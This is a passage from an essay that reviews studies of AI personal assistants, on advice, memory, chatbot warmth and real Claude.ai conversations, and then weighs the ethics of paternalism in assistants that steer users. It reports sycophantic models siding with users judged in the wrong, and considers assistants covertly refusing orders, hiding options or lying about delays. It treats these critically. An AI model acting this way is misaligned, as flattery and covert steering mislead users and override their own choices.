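The advice may still have been useful. A conversation about a sore knee could relieve the pain without changing a score that covers someone's whole life, and the trial didn't measure knee pain. It also had no human advisers for comparison, and 20 minutes with a good friend might do equally little for wellbeing three weeks later. A company that counted accepted suggestions would have considered these conversations a success, but the results show that a high rate of compliance is poor evidence of benefit.

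The version of GPT-4o that Luettgau and colleagues studied dates from May 2024. Current models are far more capable, but they don't necessarily give better personal advice. Kumar, Chahal and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Gives Advice*, asked experienced advisers, such as teachers and fitness coaches, to judge replies to 50 requests for help with self-discipline, without telling them who wrote each reply. The judges preferred both GPT-4o and GPT-5 to the top-voted human replies on Reddit, and rated GPT-4o above GPT-5 on everything except sycophancy. Both models are now old, and the judges rated the text of the advice rather than its results. But better benchmark scores don't guarantee better advice, so newer models might produce better or worse results than Luettgau and colleagues found.

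### Five days of advice

In *Tailored to you* (2026), Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied 992 people who talked to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The daily topics included setting boundaries and showing appreciation. For a third of participants, the chatbot started afresh each day. For another third, it received summaries of their earlier conversations. For the rest, it received a profile based on a long questionnaire about their personality, life events and hobbies.

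The table gives the main effects as Cohen's d, with the forgetful chatbot as the baseline for the last two columns:

| Outcome | Change per day, all groups | Effect of memory | Effect of survey profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling close to the chatbot | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Personal details shared, counted from the transcripts | 0.13 | 0.25 | Not significant |
| Accepting impossible suggestions | Measured once | 0.05 | 0.07 |
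| Accepting plausible suggestions | Measured once | 0.17 | 0.10 |

Closeness to the chatbot grew by about 0.76 between the first day and the fifth, roughly ten times the largest effect of personalisation. People also found the chatbot more competent and more useful over time, whether or not it remembered them.

The chatbot that didn't remember past conversations could still respond to everything a person said in the current one, which may be most of what makes a chat feel personal. A memory system also collects little information about a person in five days. People did notice the personalisation, since both personalised groups clearly felt that the chatbot knew more about them.

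The evidence about the effects of repeated use is weaker than the evidence about personalisation. Akbulut and colleagues randomly assigned the kinds of personalisation, but every participant had daily chats, so some of the growth in closeness could come from people settling into the study. About 10% of participants dropped out, and they may have liked the chatbot less than those who stayed.

The two reliance measures come from a task on the last day, in which the chatbot suggested unusual uses for a household object, some of them impossible. Personalisation didn't make people accept more of the impossible uses. People whose chatbot had a memory did accept a few more of the plausible ones, but this result was exploratory and not corrected for multiple comparisons.

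The results on disclosure are more worrying for privacy. People in all three groups described their conversations as about equally intimate, but in the transcripts, those whose chatbot had a memory shared an average of 3.34 personal details, compared with 3.04 for those whose chatbot had none. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.052), but the number of details shared also rose faster over the week in the memory group. People may gradually tell an assistant with memory more without noticing.

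By the end, people were more comfortable asking the chatbot for advice than asking friends (by 0.62 points), experts (0.66) or acquaintances (1.26), after adjusting for their comfort at the start. Akbulut and colleagues interpret this as people becoming less willing to ask others. But the figures compare human advisers with the chatbot, so part of each gap could come from people growing more comfortable with the chatbot.

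People whose chatbot used a survey profile remained more comfortable asking experts than those with the forgetful chatbot, by 0.30 points. The difference for friends was similar but less certain. The researchers speculate that a chatbot working from a questionnaire seems more like a machine, whereas one that remembers earlier conversations seems more like a friend and so competes with real friends. This idea is relevant to most commercial assistants, which now rely heavily on remembered conversations, but the study didn't test it.

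After the first conversation, both personalised groups also reported being less inclined to take the chatbot's advice (d = −0.35 for memory and −0.41 for the survey profile). The chatbot with a memory had nothing to remember yet, so its instructions to personalise must have caused the drop in that group by themselves. The general effect of personalisation is hard to predict, because it slightly raised the share of people who acted on advice in the UK trial but initially made people less inclined to take advice here.

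### Four weeks with a warmer or colder chatbot

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied how strongly a chatbot encouraged a relationship with its users. They steered the model, not its users, by adding a pattern of numbers to the internal activity of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model. They set the pattern's strength at five levels from −1 (cold and formal) to 1 (intensely friendly). At the friendly end, the model joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and told people about itself.

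They randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to talk to one of the five versions for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday over four weeks. Half the participants discussed emotional and personal matters, and half discussed politics. The model had access to past conversations for half the participants. A separate group of 1,506 people had a single conversation and returned a month later.

At first, people rated the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation, the gap had shrunk to 4 points because people found the friendly versions less engaging over time and the cold ones more so. They never found the friendly versions more helpful than the cold ones.

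Attachment didn't fade in the same way. Averaged over the month, people with a friendly version felt 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and they finished the study nearly 6 points more interested in AI companionship. Across all versions, this sadness grew by about 2 points a week, while the feeling that the chatbot understood them fell by 1.7. Kirk and colleagues compare this to a pattern in addiction research, where people can want something more while liking it less. However, most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when people were about to lose access, and some sadness at the end of a month-long routine is fairly normal.

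The researchers also sorted participants by whether their wanting and liking had risen or fallen, and found that 23% wanted the chatbot more while liking it less. This is not the share who were becoming dependent, because small random changes would have put some people in this group even if nobody's feelings had really changed. The comparison between versions is more informative. Friendly versions put one additional person in this group for every 23 who used them.

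A month with a friendly version made no difference to emotional health (0.00 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.05) and had no clear effect on social health. People felt a little better just after each conversation, but this effect also faded. Those who discussed emotional matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed politics. This may be because talking about oneself every day draws attention inward. Anderson and colleagues cite research linking self-focused attention with depression and anxiety, and attention to other people with higher wellbeing. A daily check-in about her feelings might therefore be less useful to Mara than it sounds.

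Memory again had mostly null effects, although people easily noticed it, rating how well the chatbot remembered them at 84 out of 100 with memory and 33 without. Even without memory, people rated the friendly versions 13 points more personalised than the cold ones. A warm manner can apparently make people feel somewhat known, which may help explain why real memory added so little in this study.

The effects on attachment were strongest at a setting of about 0.5, and the friendliness became off-putting at full strength. Kirk and colleagues estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was equivalent to a setting of about 0.28. A company that adjusted its assistant's warmth to maximise attachment could therefore choose a level that seems reasonable in any one conversation.

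Everyone in both these experiments used AI. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) tested what happens when people stop using it. In two waves in the summer of 2026, the researchers recruited 625 people who used ChatGPT as their main assistant for at least 15 minutes a day. They randomly assigned some to give up AI assistants, helped by a browser extension that blocked 36 web addresses. The paper reports that giving up AI made people less lonely and increased their contact with others.

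This result doesn't contradict Kirk and colleagues, who found no clear difference in social health between users of warm and cold chatbots, since both kinds could take up time that people would otherwise spend with each other. But participants in the deactivation trial knew they had given up AI, and may have expected to feel better or deliberately called their friends more. They were also willing to go without AI for $40 a week, so the result may not apply to the people who depend on it most.

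### Advice that takes the person's side

Sycophantic advice can affect people other than the person who receives it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than human advisers did. The models sided with the writer in 51% of the 2,000 test posts taken from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. The Decoder's report on the version that *Science* published in 2026 describes someone who asked whether it was all right to hang rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable", while the top reply on Reddit explained that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home.

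The preprint reports two experiments on how such replies affect people. In the first, 804 people imagined themselves as the writer of one of these posts and read a reply that either supported or criticised the writer. Those who read the supportive reply rated themselves 2.04 points more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were 1.45 points less willing to apologise or put things right.

In the second, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The effects were smaller but in the same direction. People whose chatbot took their side rated themselves 1.04 points higher on being in the right and 0.49 points lower on willingness to repair the relationship. They also thought the advice was better, trusted the chatbot more and were 13% more willing to use it again.

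The second experiment shows that a chatbot can shift how people judge their own quarrels, but it doesn't isolate the effect of sycophancy. Cheng and colleagues instructed the comparison chatbot to treat the person's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", and they included no neutral version, so some of the one-point gap may come from a harsh chatbot making people doubt themselves. Nobody knows who was in the wrong in each quarrel, so some people who became less sure of themselves may have had nothing to apologise for. The experiment also measured people's intentions straight after the chat, not whether anyone later apologised.

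The sycophantic chatbot was also much less likely to mention the other person or how they might see things. This suggests a practical remedy. An assistant could raise the other side of a quarrel without judging its user. If Mara complains that her sister has stopped replying, it could ask what sort of week her sister has had.

People don't seem to detect sycophancy well. Participants described the sycophantic chatbot as objective or fair about as often as they did the critical one. In the UK trial's transcripts, overall sycophancy didn't predict whether people followed the advice, but flattery did in an exploratory analysis.

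A personal assistant also has information about its user's opinions, which makes it easier to agree with them. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2026), 1,000 people spent a few minutes discussing a controversial topic, such as whether space exploration is worth the money, with a model that argued for or against. People found a model that shared their opinion more trustworthy, competent and persuasive. Matching the model's personality to theirs had little or no effect, and introverts trusted an introverted model less. If a company trains an assistant on users' approval, the most useful information the assistant has about a user may be their opinions.

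### What happens in real conversations

In experiments, researchers choose the topic and length of the chat. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) instead studied 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai from one week in December 2025. The team included researchers at Anthropic, which makes Claude. It used language models to classify the conversations so that nobody had to read private chats.

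The researchers looked for three ways a conversation could leave someone less in charge of their own life. It could distort the person's beliefs, for instance by agreeing that neighbours are spying on them. The person could also hand over to the AI a moral judgment, such as whether a partner is a bad person, or an action that ought to express their own values, such as writing a break-up message.

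Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, potential to distort beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Counting moderate cases as well, rates were much higher for the subjects a personal assistant deals with. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least one of the three problems, as did about 5% of those about health and wellness, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

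These figures measure the potential for harm. To find evidence of actual harm, Sharma and colleagues looked for signs such as regret or action based on a false belief. They found that someone adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations (about 720 in this sample) and acted against their own values in 0.018% (about 270). Some people sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted and immediately regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me".

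The true rates are probably higher, because most people who regret a message don't go back and tell the chatbot that wrote it. But the classification is imperfect, and its moderate category for actions includes people who regularly ask what to do about significant decisions, many of whom may have been getting sensible help. An assistant like Muse or a dot is meant to take actions for people, so counting delegated decisions would be a poor way to measure harm. Researchers would need to know whether the person still recognised the decisions as their own.

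Sharma and colleagues found that, among conversations users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three problems received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The share was well below average only where there were signs that users had acted against their values or made a judgment that wasn't really theirs. Users who had adopted a distorted belief still rated the conversation highly, presumably because they still held the belief.

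This fits the preference for sycophantic advice in the experiments and is a clear warning against training assistants directly on approval. It doesn't show that current training makes these problems worse. The researchers tested a preference model, which scores replies during training, on 360 prompts designed to invite these problems. Choosing the replies it scored highest didn't increase the problems or reduce them much.

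Conversations with these problems also became more common in the rated sample between late 2024 and late 2025, even within the riskiest subjects. Changes in the models could have caused this, but people could also have become more willing to confide in them, or a different group of users could have started leaving ratings.

### The trial that is still missing

The strongest evidence is that people follow AI advice. They say so in a survey, and some users in the Claude conversations sent messages word for word as Claude had written them. Two large trials found no lasting benefit to wellbeing from advice or from a warmer chatbot, but both compared one kind of AI conversation with another. The deactivation trial, which compared AI with no AI, had less reassuring results.

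The evidence on dependence is mixed. Attachment and closeness grew modestly with use, over weeks at most. Self-trust has been studied least, and it takes more than one form. Cheng and colleagues found that people became more confident they were right, while some of the Claude users no longer trusted themselves to write a text message. An assistant could have both effects on the same person. Akbulut and colleagues measured people's general confidence in their abilities and found no effect of personalisation, but they reported comparisons only between groups that all used a chatbot.

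None of these studies tested an assistant that holds a picture of someone's ideal state and works towards it for months:

| Study | Contact with the AI | What the AI knew beforehand | Last measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luettgau and colleagues | One 20-minute conversation | Questionnaire answers, in half the advice groups | Two to three weeks later |
| Akbulut and colleagues | Five conversations in five days | Past conversations or a survey profile, in two of three groups | The fifth day |
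| Kirk and colleagues | About 20 short conversations in four weeks | Past conversations, for half the participants | The end of the four weeks |
| Cheng and colleagues, second experiment | One conversation of eight rounds | Nothing | Straight afterwards |
| Sharma and colleagues | Ordinary use of Claude | Not examined | The conversation itself |

The chatbots in the trials also didn't text people in the evening, reorder lists of restaurants or act on calendars. Akbulut and colleagues told theirs to use only what people had stated and infer nothing further, so the wrong inferences that a real user model contains could not cause harm.

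The gap is partly a matter of timing, since Meta released Muse in September 2026 and a six-month trial that began that day would still be running. Ethical concerns also contribute. Luettgau and colleagues limited their participants to one structured conversation for safety reasons, and an ethics committee would be right to closely question a study that let an untested system guide people's lives for a year.

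*Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) describes the closest existing experiment, a career-planning trial by Soh and colleagues. Participants chose a career goal, picked an obstacle and a strategy, planned three steps and imagined their future selves, either in conversation with a GPT-4o agent or in a plain online journal. The researchers ran the trial with students and then with a wider online sample, and found that people who used the agent ended up less committed to their career plans.

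The agent may have helped people see that a plan didn't suit them, or it may have raised so many considerations that they lost confidence in a good plan. Either way, a program meant to help people pursue a goal changed how firmly they held it. The ideal state is an awkward target for an assistant because helping people pursue it can also change it.

Studies that only follow people who have chosen to use an assistant can't show whether it improved their wellbeing. *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (2026), for example, set out to track life satisfaction, relationships and sleep among users of the mental-health assistant Ash over their first four weeks. These are the right things to measure, but people often seek help when they feel especially bad, and many would feel better a month later anyway.

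A better trial would need at least three groups: one whose assistant uses a goal record, one with the same assistant but no goal record, and one with no assistant. A simple comparison would need about 4,400 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.06 standard deviations, the size of the gap between emotional and political conversations in Kirk and colleagues' study. Adjusting for how people were doing at the start would reduce that number considerably. The trial would also have to last long enough for the novelty to wear off, and companies would need to avoid updating the assistant during the trial, or at least record when any updates happened.

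The researchers would also have to store everyone's original goals where the assistant couldn't edit them. Suppose Mara joins the trial, drops her degree in the fourth month and reports in the sixth that she is satisfied with her life. By then, her goal record might no longer mention a degree. To judge whether the assistant had helped her, the researchers would need to know what she wanted when she joined, what the assistant had told her since, and how many people in the other two groups had dropped out of their courses.

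## When steering is paternalistic, and whether that is justified

Even if a trial like this found that assistants make people happier, Mara could still object to what hers had done. A grown woman might likewise object to her mother phoning her landlord, even if the call lowered her rent. If Mara called the assistant's behavior paternalistic, she would be complaining about how it had treated her, whatever the results.

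### Five ways to handle a curry

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin gives a fairly exact definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*. Someone acts paternalistically by doing something to another person, or by leaving something undone, when three conditions hold:

1. Interference: it interferes with the person's liberty or autonomy.
2. Consent: the person hasn't consented to it.
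3. Motive: the only reason for it is a belief that it will improve the person's welfare or promote their interests or values.

It isn't clear that software believes anything, so an assistant's motive has to come from the people who designed it to steer choices. Mills (2022) similarly argues in *The autonomous choice architect* that humans remain responsible for the influence of systems that arrange choices automatically.

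Suppose Mara asks for a curry on Thursday, and her goal record includes "save money". The assistant could remind her of the goal and then place the order. The reminder is for her own good, but it doesn't interfere with her liberty, just as, in Dworkin's comparison, a warning on a cigarette packet doesn't interfere with a smoker's. The reminders might begin to interfere if she had told the assistant to stop and it continued them every evening.

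It could list a cheap dal above the curry. Both are still on the menu, so this usually isn't interference either. Dworkin considers a narrower test, on which a nudge limits someone's autonomy if they would reject its influence once they knew about it, and it would then stop working. If Mara wouldn't mind the order once she knew about it, it is harmless. If she thought the best-rated dishes came first, and would skip the dal on learning otherwise, the list has interfered with her choice. If the restaurant had paid for the top spot, this would be advertising rather than paternalism, but that would be little better.

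An assistant could delay a user's food order by 20 minutes to give her a chance to cook instead. She asked for food now and hasn't agreed to wait, so this is mildly paternalistic. If the assistant tells her about the delay, she can cancel the delay. If it blames the restaurant, it has also lied to her.

It is hard to say whether refusing the order is paternalistic. Dworkin describes a father who doubts one child's judgment about money, so he leaves that child's share to a sibling to manage. The child had no legal claim to the inheritance, and it isn't obvious that the father interfered with anyone's liberty. A company could likewise argue that nobody has a right to make software order a curry, and that Mara can phone the restaurant. But she gave the assistant her card and access to her apps so that it would carry out her instructions, and the more she relies on it, the more she loses when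 it refuses. If the only reason for refusing is her own good, it would be odd not to call the refusal paternalistic.

Finally, it could hide the curry house from the list. Dworkin says that withholding information a person has a right to is a clear case of interference. Mara doesn't know about it, so she hasn't consented to it and can't object. Hiding is probably the most pleasant of the five to experience, but I think it is the worst, because after a refusal she at least knows that something has happened and can argue, go elsewhere or cancel her subscription.

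### Mistakes about facts, means and ends

Dworkin wants a definition of paternalism that leaves open whether it is wrong. Philosophers who accept some paternalism disagree about how much is justified. A *soft* paternalist allows interference only to check that someone is acting knowingly and voluntarily. In an example from John Stuart Mill, a man is about to cross a damaged bridge and nobody can warn him in a language he understands. A soft paternalist would stop him only to find out whether he knows about the damage, and would let him cross if he does. A *hard* paternalist thinks it is sometimes right to stop him even if he knows.

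If Mara is allergic to peanuts and the restaurant has just added them to its curry, a soft paternalist would let the assistant hold her order until she has seen a warning. Few people would object to that, but it is harder to say when a choice is voluntary. If tiredness were enough to make Mara's requests involuntary, a soft paternalist could overrule almost anything she did in the evening, and would be difficult to distinguish from a hard paternalist. A more sensible test is whether she can still understand and weigh the choice, which tired people usually can.

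Another distinction is between means and ends. Some paternalists would interfere only when people choose means that will defeat their own ends. They would restrain a man who jumps out of a window because he expects to float down, but not one who jumps because he thinks it important to be spontaneous. If Mara drinks coffee at ten because she believes it wears off in an hour, she is mistaken about means. An assistant that decided she should care more about her degree than her sister would be correcting her ends, as behaviour latticing did when it treated a man's evenings of cooking with friends as a problem.

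Correcting only means may be safer than correcting ends, but it is difficult when someone has several goals. The curry is a poor way to save money but a good way to have a relaxed evening with her sister. To call it a mistake overall, the assistant has to rank those two goals, which is a judgment about ends. It can avoid that judgment only if both goals favor the same choice or she has said which one takes priority.

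In *Internal and External Paternalism*, Ben-Moshe distinguishes kinds of paternalism by where the standard for calling something a mistake comes from. A doctor who gives blood to a Jehovah's Witness against the patient's wishes, because most of society thinks the patient's belief is mistaken, applies an external standard. An internal standard comes from the person's own values, either those of their "true" self, meaning what they have long cared about most, or those of an "ideal" self with a better imagination or more coherent views. Ben-Moshe thinks internal paternalism is easier to justify, especially if the person could come to accept the standard by thinking it over.

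This suggests that an assistant could check its reason by considering whether Mara would recognise it as her own if she were told it. "You said that short nights make you miserable" might pass, but "Successful people go to bed early" probably wouldn't. The check is much less useful if the assistant never tells her the reason, because then nobody finds out whether she would have accepted it.

### The case for steering

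Thaler and Sunstein (2003), in *Libertarian Paternalism*, support their cafeteria argument with evidence that the starting arrangement can matter a great deal. In one study of workplace pensions, initial enrolment rose from 49% to 86% when employees joined automatically unless they opted out. Requiring everyone to choose doesn't avoid the problem, because it also raises enrolment, though by less, and imposes a decision on people who would rather not make one.

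They also doubt that people always choose well for themselves. In another study, employees saw the likely retirement income from three unlabelled portfolios: their own, the average among their colleagues, and the median. Only 20% preferred their own to the median.

The argument that options have to be presented in some order is weaker for a personal assistant, which can ask Mara once whether to sort restaurants by price, rating or distance. The wording of the question could still influence her, but she would have chosen the order and know what it was.

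Thaler and Sunstein also suggest that a planner who can't measure welfare could pick the default that the fewest people opt out of. This would be a risky rule for an assistant because, as they explain, people stick with defaults partly out of inertia. If few users switch off a bedtime reminder, the rest may like it, or they may never have found the setting.

In *Brave New World?*, Sunstein (2024) makes a more ambitious case for AI. He defines a *choice engine* as a tool that uses information about a person and their preferences to recommend what to choose. Someone might ask for a laptop under $1,200 that runs for eight hours, and get a short list. Sunstein is more interested in engines that also correct for ignorance and for *present bias*, the tendency to give the future less weight than any reasonable discount rate would justify.

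He starts from the claim that ordinary nudges often reach the wrong people. Calorie labels seem to have more effect on people with good self-control than on people who struggle with it. Graphic warnings on sugary drinks show a similar pattern, and participants in a large study would have paid about $1 on average to avoid seeing them. Such a policy can improve people's choices on average and still make them worse off, if it shames the people it was meant to help and changes the habits of people who were already fine. A choice engine could help those who would benefit and leave everyone else alone.

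Sunstein's main example is buying a car. He cites a study in which buyers treated a dollar of future fuel savings as worth only 16 to 39 cents off the price. Suppose a car costs $800 more than its rival and saves $150 a year in fuel for ten years. At the study's 4% discount rate, the savings are worth about $1,217 today, so the car is a good buy. Buyers who undervalue savings as much as those in the study would put them at $195 to $475 and turn the car down. An engine could show the ten-year cost next to the price, which requires no judgment about which car the buyer ought to like.

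He concedes that the evidence on cars is mixed, since other studies find that buyers pay close attention to fuel costs. Cars are also an unusually favourable case, because the price and the savings are both in dollars. There is no common unit for comparing a fourth episode with a tired Friday. An assistant could similarly show Mara what she spends on takeaways in a year, but it would still have no figure for what the evenings are worth to her.

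Choice engines can also be more or less forceful. Some would only recommend options. Sunstein calls an engine moderately paternalistic if it adds "are you sure?" questions or extra clicks, and highly paternalistic if it forbids some options or makes them very hard to choose. He wants people to keep a high degree of freedom, and he warns that engines could be crude, be biased, or serve owners who exploit users' biases. But in *Liberal AI*, Sunstein (2026) argues that well-designed engines could preserve autonomy and make life freer.

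### The case against

Mill thought that people should run their own lives partly because they know their circumstances far better than anyone else. Outsiders must rely on general presumptions, which may be wrong or may not fit the case. An assistant with a bank feed and a sleep tracker weakens this argument, since it may have a more exact record of Mara's spending than she does. But even all her receipts might not show that her sister has had a dreadful week and needs company. Mill also argued that each person has the greatest interest in their own wellbeing. Better data doesn't change that, and the company behind the assistant also has an interest in her subscription.

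Errors in the user model can add up when a decision rests on several inferences. Suppose the assistant delays the curry because it infers that Mara is short of money, isn't celebrating anything, and would later be glad of the delay. Participants in the General User Model studies judged at most 79% of its propositions accurate. If each inference has a 79% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, all three are right only about half the time. A reminder gives Mara the chance to correct a mistake, but hiding a restaurant doesn't, so the same error rate is a much stronger reason not to hide options than not to send reminders.

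A different objection applies even if the assistant is always right. The Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* (2026), an essay replying to Sunstein, points out that Mill also valued choosing as practice, because our mental and moral powers, "like the muscular powers, are improved only by being used". Letting an assistant pick a car does very little harm, but someone who lets it make every important decision for ten years could become much less able to judge when to opt out, even if they remain just as free to do so. As the assistant improves, deferring to it seems more sensible, so the person gets less practice at choosing.

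The essay cites an experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues in which high-school students with ChatGPT did 48% better than other students on practice problems, but 17% worse in a later exam without it. This is good evidence that people can lose out on learning without noticing, but it concerns mathematics, and nobody has spent a decade following people who delegated their life choices. A tutor version that gave hints instead of answers largely removed the harm, so the objection is strongest against assistants that hand people a finished decision. The objection also matters less for decisions such as choosing a broadband plan, a skill few people would mind losing.

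Some people would find steering insulting even if it did them no harm. Dworkin describes a Kantian view on which overriding an adult's decision for their own good fails to respect them as a rational person, however mistaken the decision is. If Mara discovered that her assistant had been hiding expensive restaurants since September, she might well be angry even though she had saved money. The lack of explanation could suggest that she wasn't trusted to handle a reason. A defender could reply that nobody looked down on her, because the filtering was automatic. That partly answers the objection, but people at the company still decided that users like her needed managing.

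The last objection is that designers can present their own values as the user's ideal. Sunstein wants engines to help people choose as they would if they had enough information and no biases. The Cosmos Institute argues that the engine necessarily decides what counts as a bias. That is too strong, since Mara could write some of the standards herself. But her three words about sleep don't establish whether three hours of television is a failure of self-control or just what she likes doing, so the engine will tend to rely on the developer's idea of a normal evening.

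Even treating present bias as an error involves a judgment about values. Sunstein assumes that rational people should add up their wellbeing over their whole lives, though he acknowledges that someone might see their future self as a different person who deserves less concern. Most people would probably agree with him, but this is still a view about how to live, and an assistant built on it would present it to users as a correction.

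### When Mara has asked for it

In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose singing lures sailors to their deaths. He tells his crew to block their ears with wax, tie him to the mast and ignore him if he begs them to let him go. In a *Ulysses contract*, a person similarly asks others to hold them to a decision even if they later object.

Psychiatrists and philosophers have discussed these contracts mainly for people with recurring illnesses. Someone with bipolar disorder might ask in advance for treatment during an episode of mania, knowing that they will refuse it at the time. In a British survey published by Tania Gergel and colleagues in 2021, 82% of 565 people with bipolar disorder supported the idea. Most supporters said this was because their thinking becomes distorted when they are ill.

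Some everyday tools also let people restrict their own later choices. In 2008, a Google engineer added an optional Gmail feature called Mail Goggles, which made people solve sums before sending an email late on a weekend night. Britain's GAMSTOP scheme lets people block themselves from licensed gambling sites for six months, one year or five years, and they can't end the block early. Alice wanted a similar restriction when she told her assistant to refuse her requests for unhealthy food.

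Suppose that on Sunday Mara says, "Don't let me start an episode after eleven on a weeknight, even if I ask." She then asks for one at ten past eleven on Thursday. If the assistant refuses, it is clearly interfering with her choice for her own good. It has her consent if her Sunday instruction takes priority over her Thursday request, but Dworkin's definition includes no rule for deciding which one does.

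There is a good argument that enforcing the instruction is a service. Mara chose the rule, so the assistant isn't imposing its own idea of a good life. If nobody may ever enforce such a rule, she also can't do something she wanted to do, which is make a plan that she can't drop on Thursday. But the Mara who asks on Thursday is also an adult who understands her request, and she is the one the assistant refuses.

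Ben-Moshe discusses a much more serious conflict between an earlier and a later self. Mr. R., a rider with a wife and three children, once told his wife that he would never prefer death to life, whatever his physical condition. Two years later, a fall leaves him paralysed and dependent on a ventilator. Within days, with full capacity to decide, he asks the doctors to disconnect it. Ben-Moshe thinks there can be a case for waiting, because the shock may be keeping Mr. R. from thinking in terms of values he has long held. But if he still wants to die after talking it through over an extended period, the doctors should concede that this may be what he really wants.

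Mr. R. had told his wife what he valued, but he never asked anyone to hold him to it. Most entries in a goal record likewise state a goal without asking anyone to enforce it. By recording "Sleep more" as a goal, Mara did not consent to an assistant refusing her requests. Only an explicit instruction like the one she gave on Sunday could count as a Ulysses contract.

Ben-Moshe also mentions the philosopher John Davis's suggestion that when someone's preferences conflict, others should respect any further preference the person has about how to settle the conflict. Mara's Sunday instruction is such a preference. It carries real weight, but like her sleep goal, it comes from a time when she wasn't tempted.

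Ulysses had an unusually strong case for being tied up. He knew exactly what would change his mind and that it would distort his judgment. Giving in would have killed him, and the crew could untie him once the ship had passed the Sirens. Most of this also applies to a gambling block, but not to Mara's rule, because one late night does little harm and the rule has no end date.

Her change of mind should therefore prevail at once if something has happened that she didn't foresee, for instance if her sister is in hospital and wants to watch something with her over the phone. It should also prevail if she drops the rule on a calm Sunday, because she made the rule with the same kind of judgment. But if she merely wants another episode at ten past eleven, as she predicted she would, the assistant has good reason to hold her to the rule. Even then, a short delay seems better than a flat refusal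 when so little is at stake.

One workable design would let Mara cancel the rule whenever she likes, with the change taking effect the next morning. She couldn't undo the plan on impulse on Thursday, but the rule would never bind her for more than a night after she cancelled it. An emergency override would cover the hospital. For gambling, a longer wait is reasonable. A rule that could never be cancelled would be hard to defend for any purpose, because people would be using their freedom to give it up. Mill opposed letting people sell themselves into slavery for much the same reason.

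The option to leave matters partly because people are bad at choosing how tightly to bind themselves. In an experiment in the Philippines, the economist Anett John offered people a savings plan that let them set their own penalty for missing payments, and 55% of those who signed up paid the penalty. By contrast, Save More Tomorrow lets employees leave whenever they like, and Thaler and Sunstein report that very few do. An assistant could offer Mara's rule for two weeks and then ask whether she wants to keep it.

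### A coach the user can overrule

Anderson and colleagues partly answer the objections to steering. They want AI companies to provide at least one mode that aims at long-term wellbeing, and to let users decide whether to switch it on. Users would also choose the assistant's role. A *concierge* does what the person asks, a *collaborator* thinks it through with them, and a *coach* challenges them when it matters.

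On Thursday, a concierge would order the curry and start the series. A collaborator might ask how late Mara wants to stay up and help her fit in both the series and some reading for her essay. A coach might tell her that this is her fourth takeaway of the week, remind her that she wanted to save for a holiday, and ask whether she still wants the curry. If she says yes, the coach would place the order.

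Anderson and colleagues want the assistant to give a brief reason whenever it pushes back, without moralising, and to tie that reason to the user's stated goals or to evidence. The user could then overrule the assistant, change the goal or switch roles. The assistant could start with a nudge, move on to a direct challenge, and suggest outside help if the stakes were high. It would also look for patterns over time, such as repeated requests for reassurance or growing dependence on it for ordinary decisions.

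By Dworkin's definition, a coach that only challenges Mara isn't paternalistic, because she asked for the challenge and can ignore it. When the coach states its reason, she can also correct errors in the user model, for example by saying that her sister paid for two of the takeaways. Giving a reason does less to limit the influence of the designers' values, because Mara's goal record doesn't specify which departures deserve a challenge. The company would still decide whether the coach comments on takeaways, television or both.

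Because the user can always overrule the coach, it can't hold them to an earlier decision, as Ulysses's crew did when they kept him tied to the mast. Someone who wants an assistant to hold them to a gambling limit needs a separate, explicit agreement with its own way to end it. This division seems reasonable, since asking for frank advice is very different from asking to be restrained.

Anderson and colleagues admit that an opt-in design doesn't remove all paternalism, because defaults, labels and interface framing can still steer people. They also want independent scrutiny of these design choices. The pension figures suggest how much such choices could matter. If the concierge is the default, most users may never try anything else. If the company makes the coach the default, users have no longer opted into it. The names also make some roles more appealing than others, since fewer people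 would choose a "coach" if the menu called it a "critic".

An opt-in coach could also miss the people who most need one, as calorie labels do. Someone who already reflects on their habits may be happy to switch it on, but someone who likes constant agreement has little reason to. A company could ask everyone to pick a role when they start, so that at least nobody keeps the default just because they never got around to changing it.

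Laukkonen and colleagues similarly distinguish "consented guidance", where people authorise a system to help them act on their own longer-term goals, from "technocratic imposition", where others set or enforce those goals for them. They think some people may reasonably want an assistant that simply follows instructions, provided others can choose one that supports their development. Mara clearly consents to guidance when she switches on a coach, but it is less clear that her consent still applies after two years of updates to what the coach does.

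### When deferring fails the person

Always doing as it is told can make an assistant less safe. Anderson and colleagues count pure deference as a failure in its own right because, in their view, it reduces autonomy to "do what I say", when people can remain in control and still have an assistant that questions them or points out a trade-off. They cite reported cases in which users mentioned that they had stopped sleeping or were frightened by what was happening to them, and the chatbot carried on in the same enthusiastic tone.

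They compare assistants with human helpers, including a parent who refuses a child's requests for sweets. That example is close to the standard picture of paternalism and is a poor model for dealing with adults. Their examples of a mentor and a therapist are better. An adult who sees a therapist has chosen to be there and can leave, and a therapist who agreed with everything would be providing bad therapy.

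An assistant can also leave someone less able to decide by saying nothing. Telling Mara that her essay is due tomorrow doesn't restrict her choices, and no plausible objection to paternalism requires an assistant to withhold the date.

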